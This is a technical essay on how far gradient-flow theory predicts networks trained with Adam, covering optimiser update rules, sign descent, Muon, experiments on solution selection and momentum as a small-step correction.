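# Whether gradient-flow models of training predict how Adam-trained networks behave

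## Gradient flow, SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually many thousands of them, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The optimiser is the rule that computes each step.

Much of the mathematical theory of training studies gradient flow, an idealised optimiser that moves the weights continuously, and without randomness, in the direction that reduces the network's error fastest. This idealisation has allowed theorists to prove many results. Most large networks of the past decade, however, were trained with Adam. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced this optimiser for noisy problems with many weights. It takes finite steps, works from random samples of the data and rescales each weight's gradient separately. How far theorems about gradient flow apply to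 networks trained with Adam is an open question in learning theory. The question also matters to some arguments about AI systems, because claims about the goals a system acquires in training sometimes rest on claims about what gradient descent tends to find.

### The update rules

Write $w$ for the list of all the weights and $L(w)$ for the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network with weights $w$ fits the training examples. For a language model the loss is usually the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. Taken together, the entries point in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the other way:

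$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Computing $\nabla L$ exactly requires a pass through the whole dataset at every step (full-batch training), which is impractical for large datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces $\nabla L(w_t)$ with $g_t$, the gradient on a random batch of examples. This estimate equals the true gradient on average, but it varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

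Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, m_t$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the average covers about ten steps. Some papers drop the factor $(1-\beta_1)$, which makes every step ten times as large at that setting, so learning rates may not be comparable between papers.

RMSProp, which first circulated in 2012 through an online lecture and not a paper, keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides by its root:

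$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The squaring, square root and division all act on each coordinate separately. The stability constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Adam keeps both averages and corrects each for having started at zero:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

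Kingma and Ba suggested $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) says that $\beta_2 = 0.95$ is now much more common for language models.

Adam's bias correction prevents an oversized first step. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the average after one step is only $v_1 = 0.001\, g_1^2$, and its square root is about $0.032\,|g_1|$. RMSProp with the same $\beta_2$ and no correction would therefore take a first step about 32 times the learning rate. Adam divides $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$. Kingma and Ba found that leaving out the correction often made training diverge when $\beta_2$ was close to one. Adam also averages gradients before dividing by their averaged magnitude, whereas RMSProp with momentum averages them after the division.

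The factors $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$ are Adam's preconditioner, the general term for whatever an optimiser multiplies the gradient by before stepping.

One more ingredient is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under SGD this is the same as adding a penalty proportional to $\|w\|^2$ to the loss, and software libraries long treated the two as one thing. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that they come apart once the optimiser rescales coordinates unequally: no choice of penalty reproduces the decay. The reason is easy to see from Adam's formula. The penalty's gradient goes into $g_t$ and passes through the division along with everything else, so a weight with large gradients hardly decays at all. Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the decay out of the averages:

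$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda w_t \right)$$

On image classification, AdamW's decoupled weight decay cut test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. Papers on language models often write "Adam" when they mean AdamW. The well-known equivalence between weight decay and an L2 penalty holds exactly for SGD but fails for Adam, which is a small reason to be cautious about applying gradient-flow results to Adam.

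### What gradient flow leaves out

Rearranging the rule for gradient descent gives $(w_{t+1} - w_t)/\eta = -\nabla L(w_t)$. As $\eta$ goes to zero the left side becomes a derivative, and what remains is gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w)$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so a thousand steps at $\eta = 0.001$ make up one unit. Much of the equation's appeal is that the loss can never rise along the flow, because $dL/dt = \nabla L \cdot dw/dt = -\|\nabla L\|^2$. There is also no learning rate to tune and no randomness from sampling batches.

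Gradient flow leaves out three features of Adam. Adam measures the gradient at one point and then takes a finite step, which, if large enough, overshoots and makes the weights oscillate. It computes each gradient from a batch, which adds sampling noise. It also rescales the update separately for each coordinate. If $\beta_1$ stays fixed while $\eta$ shrinks, gradient descent has the same limit with or without momentum, because a memory of, say, ten steps covers a vanishing stretch of time.

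Lowering the learning rate makes finite steps matter less, and enlarging the batch makes noise matter less, but neither removes Adam's rescaling of the gradient. If there is no noise and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ stay fixed as the step size goes to zero, Adam approaches $dw/dt = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(w))$ instead of gradient flow, and every coordinate moves at the same speed. *Why $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) traces this limit to work from 2022, which distinguished it from another in which both $\beta$s approach one as the step size vanishes, so Adam keeps its memory of past gradients.

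Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, model Adam in continuous time and keep its memory of past gradients. The running averages of the gradient and its square follow $dm/dt = c_1(g - m)$ and $dv/dt = c_2(g^2 - v)$, and the weights move along $-\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$. Since Adam can also be modeled in continuous time, the dispute over using gradient flow as a model of Adam is about which equation to use, not simply about whether time is continuous.

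Adam's rescaling disappears in one regime, when $\epsilon$ is far larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ in every coordinate. All the denominators are then about equal to $\epsilon$, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. A theorem that keeps $\epsilon$ fixed while the gradients go to zero ends up in this regime. Gronich and Vardi leave $\epsilon$ out of their analysis for that reason, remarking that in practice it is typically negligible throughout training. Orvieto and Gower found that $\epsilon$ was not crucial in their language models and that a very small value worked. A result about Adam that depends on $\epsilon$ eventually dominating the denominator therefore deserves some suspicion.

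### Two coordinates, with and without noise

Suppose a network has two weights, with gradients of 100 and 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.001. Gradient descent moves the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.00001, so the first moves 10,000 times as far. On Adam's first step, $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so each weight's update is the learning rate times $g_1/(|g_1| + \epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, this ratio is within about one part in a million of 1 for both weights, so both move by about 0.001.

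Adam's step still goes downhill, since each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. But it points 45 degrees away from the gradient descent step, which runs almost exactly along the first axis.

Multiplying the loss by a thousand makes a gradient descent step a thousand times as long but leaves Adam's step unchanged, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's update. Kingma and Ba counted this among the method's advantages, along with the fact that the learning rate roughly caps how far any weight moves in a step. A step can exceed that cap when a coordinate's gradient has been zero for a long time and then becomes nonzero. The default settings then give a ratio of $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, so the weight moves by about three times the learning rate.

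The rescaling also makes Adam's path depend on the choice of coordinate axes. If the coordinates are rotated, gradient descent follows the same path, rotated with them, but Adam follows a different path. *Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) compared SGD with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every coordinate by the same amount, on quadratic losses in 100 dimensions. On a loss with very uneven curvature, sign descent clearly beat SGD when the directions of high and low curvature lined up with the axes. After a random rotation, the two did about equally well. Gradient flow does not depend on the choice of axes, so no result about it can capture this effect.

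Adam's average step also depends on how noisy the gradient is relative to its mean. Suppose a coordinate's gradient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 across batches. The average of its square is $0.1^2 + 1^2 = 1.01$, whose square root is about 1.005. The running average $m$ fluctuates around 0.1, so Adam moves this weight by an average of $0.1/1.005$, or about a tenth, of the learning rate. A coordinate with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 moves by almost the full learning rate. One with mean 10 and standard deviation 100 also moves by about a tenth of the learning rate, although its gradients are a hundred times as large as those in the first case.

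What Adam responds to, then, is the ratio of signal to noise. Kingma and Ba used that phrase for $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, with an apology for stretching it. Balles and Hennig made the dependence explicit by rewriting the update, with $\epsilon$ ignored, as a sign and a magnitude:

$$\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} = \operatorname{sign}(m_t)\cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (v_t - m_t^2)/m_t^2}}$$

If the averages $m_t$ and $v_t$ track the gradient's true mean and mean square, then $v_t - m_t^2$ estimates its variance, and the second factor is $1/\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\mu^2}$ for a gradient with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, this factor is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, as before.

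The step in that example is a tenth of the learning rate only when averaged over many steps, so that the fluctuations cancel. Individual steps vary widely because $m$ averages only about ten noisy gradients. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and independent, normally distributed gradients, $m$ has a standard deviation of about 0.23 around its mean of 0.1. A typical step is therefore about a quarter of the learning rate, and roughly one step in three goes in the wrong direction.

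Making the batch a hundred times larger reduces the gradient's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 and raises Adam's average step from a tenth of the learning rate to about seven tenths. SGD's average step does not change, because the mean gradient is the same. To a first approximation, the noise in SGD can be treated as jitter added to gradient flow. In Adam, the noise enters the denominator of the update and sets the speed of each coordinate, so adding jitter to gradient flow does not make it an accurate model of Adam.

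### Adam with the averages switched off

Set $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \epsilon = 0$. Then $m_t = g_t$ and $v_t = g_t^2$, and the update is $g_t/\sqrt{g_t^2}$, which is the sign of the gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \operatorname{sign}(g_t)$$

This is sign descent. As Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple*, Adam's first step is always a sign descent step, whatever the values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Theorists like sign descent because each update depends only on the current gradient, and several results described as being about Adam are strictly about sign descent.

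*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) tested how much the magnitude factor in Balles and Hennig's formula matters by shuffling it, so that each coordinate received another coordinate's factor. Training went much as before, which suggested that the update's effect comes mostly from its sign. Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models and found plain sign descent a weaker substitute for Adam than this result implied. Their main comparison used models of 160 million parameters, with each optimiser carefully tuned, and scored them by perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). SGD with momentum reached 53.62, plain sign descent 36.78 and Adam 21.86. Signum, which takes the sign of the running average of gradients, reached 23.23.

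Signum closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam, but Adam reached Signum's final performance with three quarters of the training budget. The two studies need not conflict, because shuffling preserves the overall size of the step and changes only which coordinate gets which factor, while Signum discards the factors. Sign descent without momentum, the version easiest to prove theorems about, closes only about half of the gap. It models Adam much better than gradient flow does in one respect, the equal treatment of large and small gradients. But it omits the dependence on noise, since every coordinate takes a full step every time, however unreliable its gradient.

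### Four things a model of training might predict

Gradient flow could predict several different things about an Adam-trained network. It might predict the path, meaning the sequence of weights from start to finish. Less ambitiously, it might predict only the solution, meaning the weights at which training ends. It might predict the features used, meaning the properties of an input that the network's output depends on, such as the shape of an animal or the grass behind it. Or it might predict only the network's behaviour on new inputs.

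These methods behave differently on a problem small enough to solve by hand. The model has two weights and predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The only training example has inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ and target 5, and both weights start at zero. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fit it perfectly.

With squared error the gradient is always a multiple of $(2, 1)$, so gradient flow moves straight along that direction and stops at $w = (2, 1)$. Gradient descent, SGD and momentum also stay on that line, so they end at the same point if the learning rate is small enough for them to converge. The second coordinate's gradient is always half the first's, but with $\epsilon = 0$ Adam's division cancels that difference, so both weights change by the same amount at each step. If the learning rate decays so that Adam settles, it ends at $(5/3, 5/3)$.

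Gradient flow gets both the path and the solution wrong. It also gets the features wrong in a modest sense, since Adam's solution weights the second input as heavily as the first. Whether it gets the behaviour wrong depends on the new input. Both solutions predict 10 on $(4, 2)$, but on $(0, 1)$ gradient flow predicts 1 and Adam predicts 1.67. Adam's rescaling caused all of these errors, since finite steps and momentum made no difference to where training ended and there was almost no noise.

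A theory that predicted the exact path of the weights during training would get everything else right as well, but a theory can miss the path badly and still be right about behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A large measured distance between two weight paths is therefore weak evidence of different behaviour. Equal test accuracy is also weak evidence that two networks depend on the same features, because different features can agree on the test data. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient flow and sign descent learn different features from the same synthetic data, though neither solution fails at the task.

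### What large models use in 2025 and 2026

Orvieto and Gower called Adam the default for large-scale training in May 2025, but this is no longer true for much of the field. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that open frontier models released since 2025 with a published training recipe and a mixture-of-experts design (each token passes through only part of the network) use a newer optimiser, Muon, as their main one. The claim does not cover closed models, whose developers mostly don't publish their recipes.

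Muon, which Jordan and others proposed in 2024, works on a whole weight matrix at a time. It keeps a momentum matrix $M$ and replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix before stepping. In exact terms, any matrix factors as $M = U \Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the amounts by which $M$ stretches each of those directions. Muon discards $\Sigma$:

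$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top$$

The update then has the same strength in every direction. If $M$ is a two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 0.01, $UV^\top$ is the identity, and both diagonal entries move by the same amount, as they did on Adam's first step. But Muon equalises along the matrix's singular directions, whereas Adam equalises along the coordinate axes. Rotating the rows or columns of the weight matrix therefore rotates Muon's update in the same way.

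In practice Muon only approximates this, usually with five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, as *NorMuon* (2025) describes. The approximation can be loose. With the leading coefficient that *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists, each round multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.4. In the example above, five rounds would bring the weaker direction up to about a twentieth of full strength, compared with a ratio of one to 10,000 under gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi's theorems assume the exact version.

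Developers still use Adam alongside Muon, because Muon applies only to matrices and they generally do not use it for all of those. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open models, describes using Muon for most of the network and AdamW for the token embeddings, the prediction head and the normalisation weights. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes using a third method, based on momentum, for the embeddings and the prediction head, and AdamW for the normalisation weights, biases and scaling factors. Adam therefore trains only a minority of the weights in some of the newest models.

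The speedup from switching to Muon may be smaller than the enthusiasm for it suggests. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2026), the conference version of the same study, found that optimisers like Muon trained 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Whatever the speedup, switching does little to make gradient flow a better model of training, because Muon, like Adam, rescales the gradient before every step, and this rescaling remains even when the step size is small.

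## Three views on what gradient-flow results are worth

Most researchers who have written about whether gradient-flow results apply to Adam take one of three positions. The first is that gradient flow is good enough, because the loss and the architecture largely determine which function a network learns, and the optimiser mostly affects the speed. The second is that plain gradient flow fails to predict Adam's behaviour, but a corrected differential equation can predict it. The third is that the optimiser determines which solution training reaches, so one can infer little about Adam from a theorem about gradient flow until somebody proves a counterpart for Adam.

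### Gradient flow is good enough

A large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and almost all of them would do badly on new inputs. Trained networks usually do well, so something must favour the good solutions. Defenders of gradient flow can argue that the optimiser is not what favours them:

1. Of all the weight settings that fit the training data, the great majority compute one of a small number of simple functions.
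2. The architecture and the data determine which functions those are.
3. An optimiser that starts from random weights will usually end at a function that many weight settings compute, because such a function is hard to miss.
4. Different optimisers therefore find roughly the same functions, and what theorists prove about the functions gradient flow finds is roughly true of Adam.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues provide the evidence for the first three steps. The fourth step goes beyond their argument, since they wanted to explain why large networks do well on new data, not to defend gradient flow.

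They compared two ways of arriving at a network that classifies every training example correctly. One is to draw all the weights at random, again and again, and keep only the draws that happen to fit the training set $S$. The chance that such a draw computes a function $f$ is the Bayesian posterior, $P_B(f|S)$, and no optimiser plays any part in it. The other is ordinary training: draw the initial weights at random, run the optimiser until the first pass through the data that ends with no training errors, and record the resulting function. The chance of getting $f$ this way is $P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)$. For any function that fits the training set,

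$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the chance that an untrained random network computes $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that it fits the training set. Since $P(S)$ is the same for every $f$, the posterior ranks functions exactly as an untrained network does. If trained networks follow the same ranking, the optimiser has added little.

To make the comparison feasible, Mingard and colleagues used two-class tasks, such as telling odd digits from even ones, and counted two networks as computing the same function if they labeled a small test set, usually of 100 images, identically. That still leaves $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions for 100 images. They estimated $P_{\text{OPT}}$ by training many networks, typically between 10,000 and a million per experiment. Randomly drawn networks would almost never fit 10,000 training images, so they estimated $P_B$ with a Gaussian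 process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide random networks and can be conditioned on the data mathematically.

The optimisers were SGD, Adam, RMSProp, Adagrad and Adadelta. Adagrad and Adadelta, like RMSProp, divide each coordinate of the gradient by a measure of its past size. The networks were fully connected, convolutional or recurrent. The data were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar readings of the ionosphere.

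In the cleanest experiment, a fully connected network learned the digits with SGD and squared error. A million training runs and a million posterior samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probability estimates for a shared function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas an average function has a posterior probability of about $10^{-30}$. The estimates also correlated for the other optimisers, networks and datasets, though less tightly in some cases. For the film reviews, the approximate posterior had to be multiplied by 115,000 to put it on the right scale, so that experiment supports the ranking of functions more than their absolute probabilities.

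Mingard and colleagues attribute the agreement to how widely these probabilities vary. If one function occupies a billion times as much of weight space as another, an optimiser would need an extremely strong bias toward the second to make it the more likely result.

A factor of ten is small compared with thirty orders of magnitude, but optimisers can still differ within it in ways people care about. In the experiment comparing the four adaptive optimisers on the digits, with cross-entropy loss and a batch size of 128, average test error was 2.20% for Adam, 2.63% for Adagrad, 1.23% for Adadelta and 1.02% for RMSProp. Adam made about twice as many errors as RMSProp, although the two differ only in momentum and bias correction. The learning rates were mostly software defaults, so poor tuning may explain some of this. The experiment did not include SGD, so it does not show how SGD and Adam differ,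 which is the contrast that matters most here.

The agreement also depends on the data. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the functions that appeared under both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the trained networks' probability. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, functions from the posterior sample covered only about 40% of Adagrad's probability. Step 3 therefore seems to need plentiful, clean data. Language modelling differs because the next token is often unpredictable and large models do not normally reach zero training error.

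The neural tangent kernel was the only model in the study that resembled gradient flow. It describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. On the digits, the kernel and SGD had similar average test error, at 1.69% and 1.88%. SGD also found every function that the kernel found, but those functions made up only 65.8% of SGD's probability, which counts against step 4. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small steps caused the gap, though the infinite width could also be responsible, since it stops a network trained this way from learning new features.

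### Plain gradient flow fails but a corrected flow works

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, observe that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically reaches the edge of stability, where the weights bounce back and forth across the steepest directions of the loss without diverging. Gradient flow doesn't bounce, and it takes a different path. They reason that the bouncing is hard to follow step by step but much simpler on average, so a differential equation, the central flow, can describe the smoothed path. In tests on practical network architectures, the predicted loss curves closely match the smoothed curves of both gradient descent and RMSProp. They conclude that theorists can keep using differential equations, provided they use equations that describe the smoothed path.

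I find this more demanding evidence than a theorem about a simplified network, because a numerical prediction about a real training run can turn out wrong. But the derivations are informal, and the equations cover full-batch training without Adam's momentum. Other theorists model minibatch noise with stochastic differential equations, which add a random term to a flow. Cohen and colleagues object that the equations for SGD reduce to gradient flow when the noise vanishes, and so fail at the edge of stability as gradient flow does.

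This position is closer than it appears to the view that each optimiser needs its own theory. RMSProp's central flow is a different equation from gradient descent's, so a theorem about one does not automatically hold for the other. Both equations are derived by the same method.

### The optimiser selects the solution

One view is that different optimisers need separate theories. A network with more weights than training examples usually has many weight settings that fit the data equally well, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how the optimiser moves from there. Adam moves differently from gradient descent, so it can end at a different solution, and a theorem about which solution gradient flow reaches may not hold for Adam.

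Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved the key step for linear models with squared error. Every gradient in such a model is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent from zero can reach only weights of that form. The only weights of that form that fit the data are those with the smallest Euclidean norm. The division in Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad removes this restriction. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and $y$ the list of labels. If some multiple of $\operatorname{sign}(X^\top y)$ fits the data, all three methods converge to it from zero. The two-weight problem in the previous section is a case of this lemma.

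They then constructed a problem in which the difference is disastrous. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, with $+1$ somewhat more common. The first input equals the label, and the next two are always 1. Each positive example also has one private input, and each negative example has five. A private input equals 1 for its own example and 0 for all others. Only the first input helps predict the labels of new examples.

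Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative training examples. The smallest-norm solution gives the first input a weight of about 0.97 and each constant input about 0.01, which classifies new examples perfectly. Adam's solution gives every weight that matters a size of 1/4. For a new negative example, the first input contributes $-1/4$ and the two constants together contribute $+1/2$, so the output is wrongly positive, at $+1/4$. Adam's solution classifies the negative training examples correctly only because of their private inputs, and it labels every new example positive.

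The experiments in the same paper are less decisive. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. But the adaptive methods also fit the training data worse by the end of training, so the gap may not come from differences between solutions that fit equally well. The results for a sentence-parsing model are better evidence, because Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst perplexity on held-out text.

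Wilson and colleagues advised practitioners to reconsider adaptive methods, but that advice now looks poor for language models. Their experiments predate AdamW, and Adam beat SGD by a wide margin in Orvieto and Gower's much larger comparison. The claim that the two methods find different solutions does not depend on which solution is better. Vasudeva and colleagues also hold that the optimiser determines which solution training reaches, but they conclude nearly the opposite about quality, finding that Adam relies less than SGD on misleading features. They add that SGD's preference for simple solutions can help when new data resemble the training data.

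Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, want researchers to design optimisers for the solutions they produce. They argue that the field has judged optimisers mainly by speed because it pictures training as a descent into a single bowl, where speed is all that an optimiser can change. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimisers can end in different ones. (The linear example makes the point even without several bowls, since one bowl with a flat bottom also has many lowest points.)

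They also distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from those that training can reach. For example, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but gradients that shrink to almost nothing over long sequences may prevent training from finding the necessary weights. If so, counting the weight settings that compute a function, as in the argument for gradient flow, could be a misleading guide to how often training finds that function.

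Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of the handwritten digits, one after another, using SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser whose preconditioner also accounts for interactions between weights. They tuned each optimiser separately and started all three from the same weights. Shampoo's networks forgot the earlier tasks least, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. In a related test, networks learned the digits two at a time. Adam's were accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate, whereas Shampoo's retained some accuracy on earlier pairs. The paper describes these tests as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method. The results show that a preconditioner can change more than training speed, but the main contrast is between Shampoo and the other two optimisers, not between SGD and Adam.

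Their other example is about sparsity, meaning a solution in which most weights are close to zero. An existing method replaces each weight $\theta$ with a power of a new variable, $\theta = \varphi^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, and trains $\varphi$ instead. For a positive weight, gradient flow on $\varphi$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \alpha\varphi^{\alpha-1}\,\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -\alpha^2\,\theta^{\,2-2/\alpha}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

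Small weights therefore move very slowly, and many stay near zero, where the user can delete them. Pascanu and colleagues point out that a preconditioner of $|\theta|^\beta$ could produce the same effect without changing the network. By the equation above, setting $\beta = 2 - 2/\alpha$ makes the two methods exactly equivalent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The original method loses much of its effect when combined naively with Adam, because Adam's division counteracts the slowing of small weights. This is a fairly direct example of Adam changing a property of the solution.

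They also raise an objection that the example suggests. If a change of variables can have the same effect as a preconditioner, why put the preference into the optimiser? They accept the equivalence but answer that changing the optimiser is sometimes easier, especially when fine-tuning a network whose architecture is already fixed. The equivalence also gives gradient-flow theorists some hope, since gradient flow in new variables can reproduce the effect of certain preconditioners. But Adam's factors depend on past gradients as well as the current weights, so a fixed change of variables will not generally reproduce them.

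### Where the views part

The three views disagree less than they seem to. Mingard and colleagues measured behaviour on new inputs, Cohen and colleagues predict the path training takes, and Wilson and colleagues proved a result about the solution it reaches, so all of them could be right. The views still conflict on four questions that experiments can address.

One could test whether real steps are small enough for gradient flow to apply by training a network twice with full-batch gradient descent from the same initial weights, once at a normal learning rate and once at a tiny one. If both runs learn the same function, finite steps are no obstacle to using gradient flow, even if the weights followed different paths. If the functions differ and a central flow predicts the difference, that favours a corrected version of the gradient-flow equation. If no smooth equation predicts it, theorists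 will have to analyse the discrete steps.

Adam's rescaling of the gradient can provably change the solution in linear models, but it is unclear how much this matters in ordinary networks. A natural test is to compare the difference between Adam and SGD, both well tuned and trained to the same loss, with the difference between two runs of the same optimiser that start from different random weights. If the first difference is no larger than the second, gradient flow is probably good enough for predicting behaviour. If it is reliably larger, that would favour separate theories, especially if a theorem about Adam had predicted its direction. If a central flow predicted which solution each optimiser reached, that would also strengthen the case for a corrected equation.

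The Mingard study cannot establish whether rescaling changes the features a network learns, because its test images resembled its training images. A better test would train networks on data in which two features both predict the label, then test them on data in which those features predict different labels. If networks trained with Adam and SGD rely on the same feature, that supports the view that architecture and data determine what is learned. If they rely on different features at equal training loss, and careful tuning does not remove the difference, each optimiser needs its own account of feature learning.

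If the difference between Adam and SGD is about the same with small batches as with the full dataset, theorists can leave noise out, and central flows and theorems about sign descent lose little by doing so. If the difference shrinks or reverses as the batch grows, some of what looks like an effect of rescaling depends on noise, which would favour stochastic differential equations over corrections that ignore it. Results from Mingard and colleagues give some reason to expect noise to complicate the comparison. Adam with a batch size of 32 found functions with nearly the same frequencies as RMSProp with a batch size of 128, and smaller batches reduced test error under cross-entropy but increased it under squared error.

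## Momentum and small finite steps as corrections to the flow

At small learning rates, momentum only changes the speed of the flow, and a small extra term in the equation corrects most of the error from taking finite steps. The effect of Adam's separate rescaling of each coordinate does not become small, so gradient flow with these corrections captures only part of Adam's behaviour, even under these favourable conditions.

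### Momentum at small steps

The effect of momentum is easiest to see without the factor $(1-\beta)$ in front of the gradient:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, m_t$$

Consider a single gradient $g_s$. It moves the weights by $-\eta g_s$ on the step at which the optimiser computes it, by $-\eta\beta g_s$ on the next step, by $-\eta\beta^2 g_s$ on the one after, and so on. The total is

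$$-\eta\,(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots)\, g_s = -\frac{\eta}{1-\beta}\, g_s$$

Momentum with learning rate $\eta$ and coefficient $\beta$ eventually moves the weights as far in response to each gradient as plain gradient descent with step size $\eta/(1-\beta)$, which is ten times the nominal learning rate at $\beta = 0.9$. Momentum spreads that move over about ten steps, but if the weights hardly move in that time, the delay makes little difference to the later gradients. Adam multiplies each new gradient by $(1-\beta_1)$ in its momentum average, which cancels the speed-up.

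In *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*, Kovachki and Stuart (2019) proved that, for full-batch training on smooth losses, the momentum path stays within a constant times the learning rate $\eta$ of gradient flow run $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast, over any fixed stretch of time. The same holds for Nesterov momentum, a variant that measures the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. On a two-dimensional quadratic loss, both methods at first oscillated around the flow. The oscillations were larger when the two directions had very different curvatures, and they shrank as the learning rate fell.

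People often picture momentum as a heavy ball rolling downhill. Kovachki and Stuart derived the equation for that ball,

$$\frac{\eta(1+\beta)}{2}\,\frac{d^2w}{dt^2} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w)$$

and its mass, the coefficient of the acceleration, is proportional to the learning rate. At small learning rates the ball is so light that friction almost immediately makes it follow the slope.

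They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits with $\beta = 0.9$. The final training errors were:

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Plain descent at $10\eta$ | Momentum | Nesterov momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 10.65 | 10.68 | 10.68 |
| 1/4 | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.46 |
| 1/2 | 4.39 | 4.02 | 3.72 |
| 1 | no result | 3.68 | 3.28 |

The three methods are nearly interchangeable at the smallest learning rate, but all of them do badly there. The lowest errors come from the learning rates at which the equivalence fails. (The missing result presumably means that plain descent diverged.)

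These training runs used batches of 200 images, but the theorem leaves out sampling noise. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) includes that noise and compares momentum with plain SGD at the matching step size $\eta$. After a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, the two methods' distributions of outcomes differ by at most order $\sqrt{\eta/(1-\beta)}$. The paper also studies a much longer stretch, of order $1/\eta^2$ steps, in which training has already reached a connected set of minima and noise slowly pushes the weights along it. Both methods drift along the set in the same way, so momentum does not change which minima they tend to reach.

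Momentum averages gradients, which reduces the noise in each step. With independent gradients and $\beta = 0.9$, the variance of a single step falls to $1/19$ of its value under SGD. But momentum reuses each gradient's error in later steps, so the errors of successive steps point in similar directions and accumulate. After many steps the weights are about as spread out as they would be under SGD, although their path is much smoother.

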